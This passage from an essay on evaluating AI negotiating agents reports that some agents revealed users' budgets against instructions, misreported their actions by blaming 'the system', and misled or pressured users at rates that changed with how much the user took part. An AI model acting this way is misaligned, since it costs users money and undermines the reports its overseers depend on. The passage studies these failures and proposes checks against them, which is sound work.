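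An agent can stay within its limit and still waste the user's money. In the same experiment, the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after they had revealed their budget, against instructions, to a seller who asked for it. So the provider should repeat the negotiation with a higher limit and see whether the price goes up. If it does, the agent shouldn't know the limit. It can bargain towards a target price while separate software holds the limit.

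The provider also needs a record of every departure from what the user asked for. For the buyer, an entry might read: "The buyer asked to make sure of winning. The bid would have been 55, but the agent bid 46 because there are two rivals, not seven. This lowered the chance of winning from 68% to 48% and raised the average profit from 3.40 to 6.67." Ordinary software should record these facts, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In one of the simulated negotiations, an agent promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

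Finally, the agent should behave equally well whether or not the user is watching. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compares four situations. Misconduct here includes false statements, invented time pressure and, towards the other side, terms outside the scope of the deal.

| The user | Change in the user's payout | Runs with misconduct towards the other side | Runs with misconduct towards the user |
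|---|---|---|---|
| Is absent | – | 2.6% | – |
| Only ever leaves it to the agent | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Takes part at the start only | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

A user who explains what she wants should get a better deal, so the higher payouts are not concerning. The misconduct is concerning because it appeared even when the user contributed nothing. It also had almost no relation to the payout, so a provider that looked only at prices would have missed it. Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

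Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16% and GPT-5.6 Terra in under 2%. The judge was another OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's models, and no real users took part. But a provider can copy the method at little expense. It can run each negotiation once without a user, once with a user who always answers "I'll leave it to you", and once with a user who takes part, then read what the agent said to both sides. It would have to repeat the test whenever it switched to a new model.
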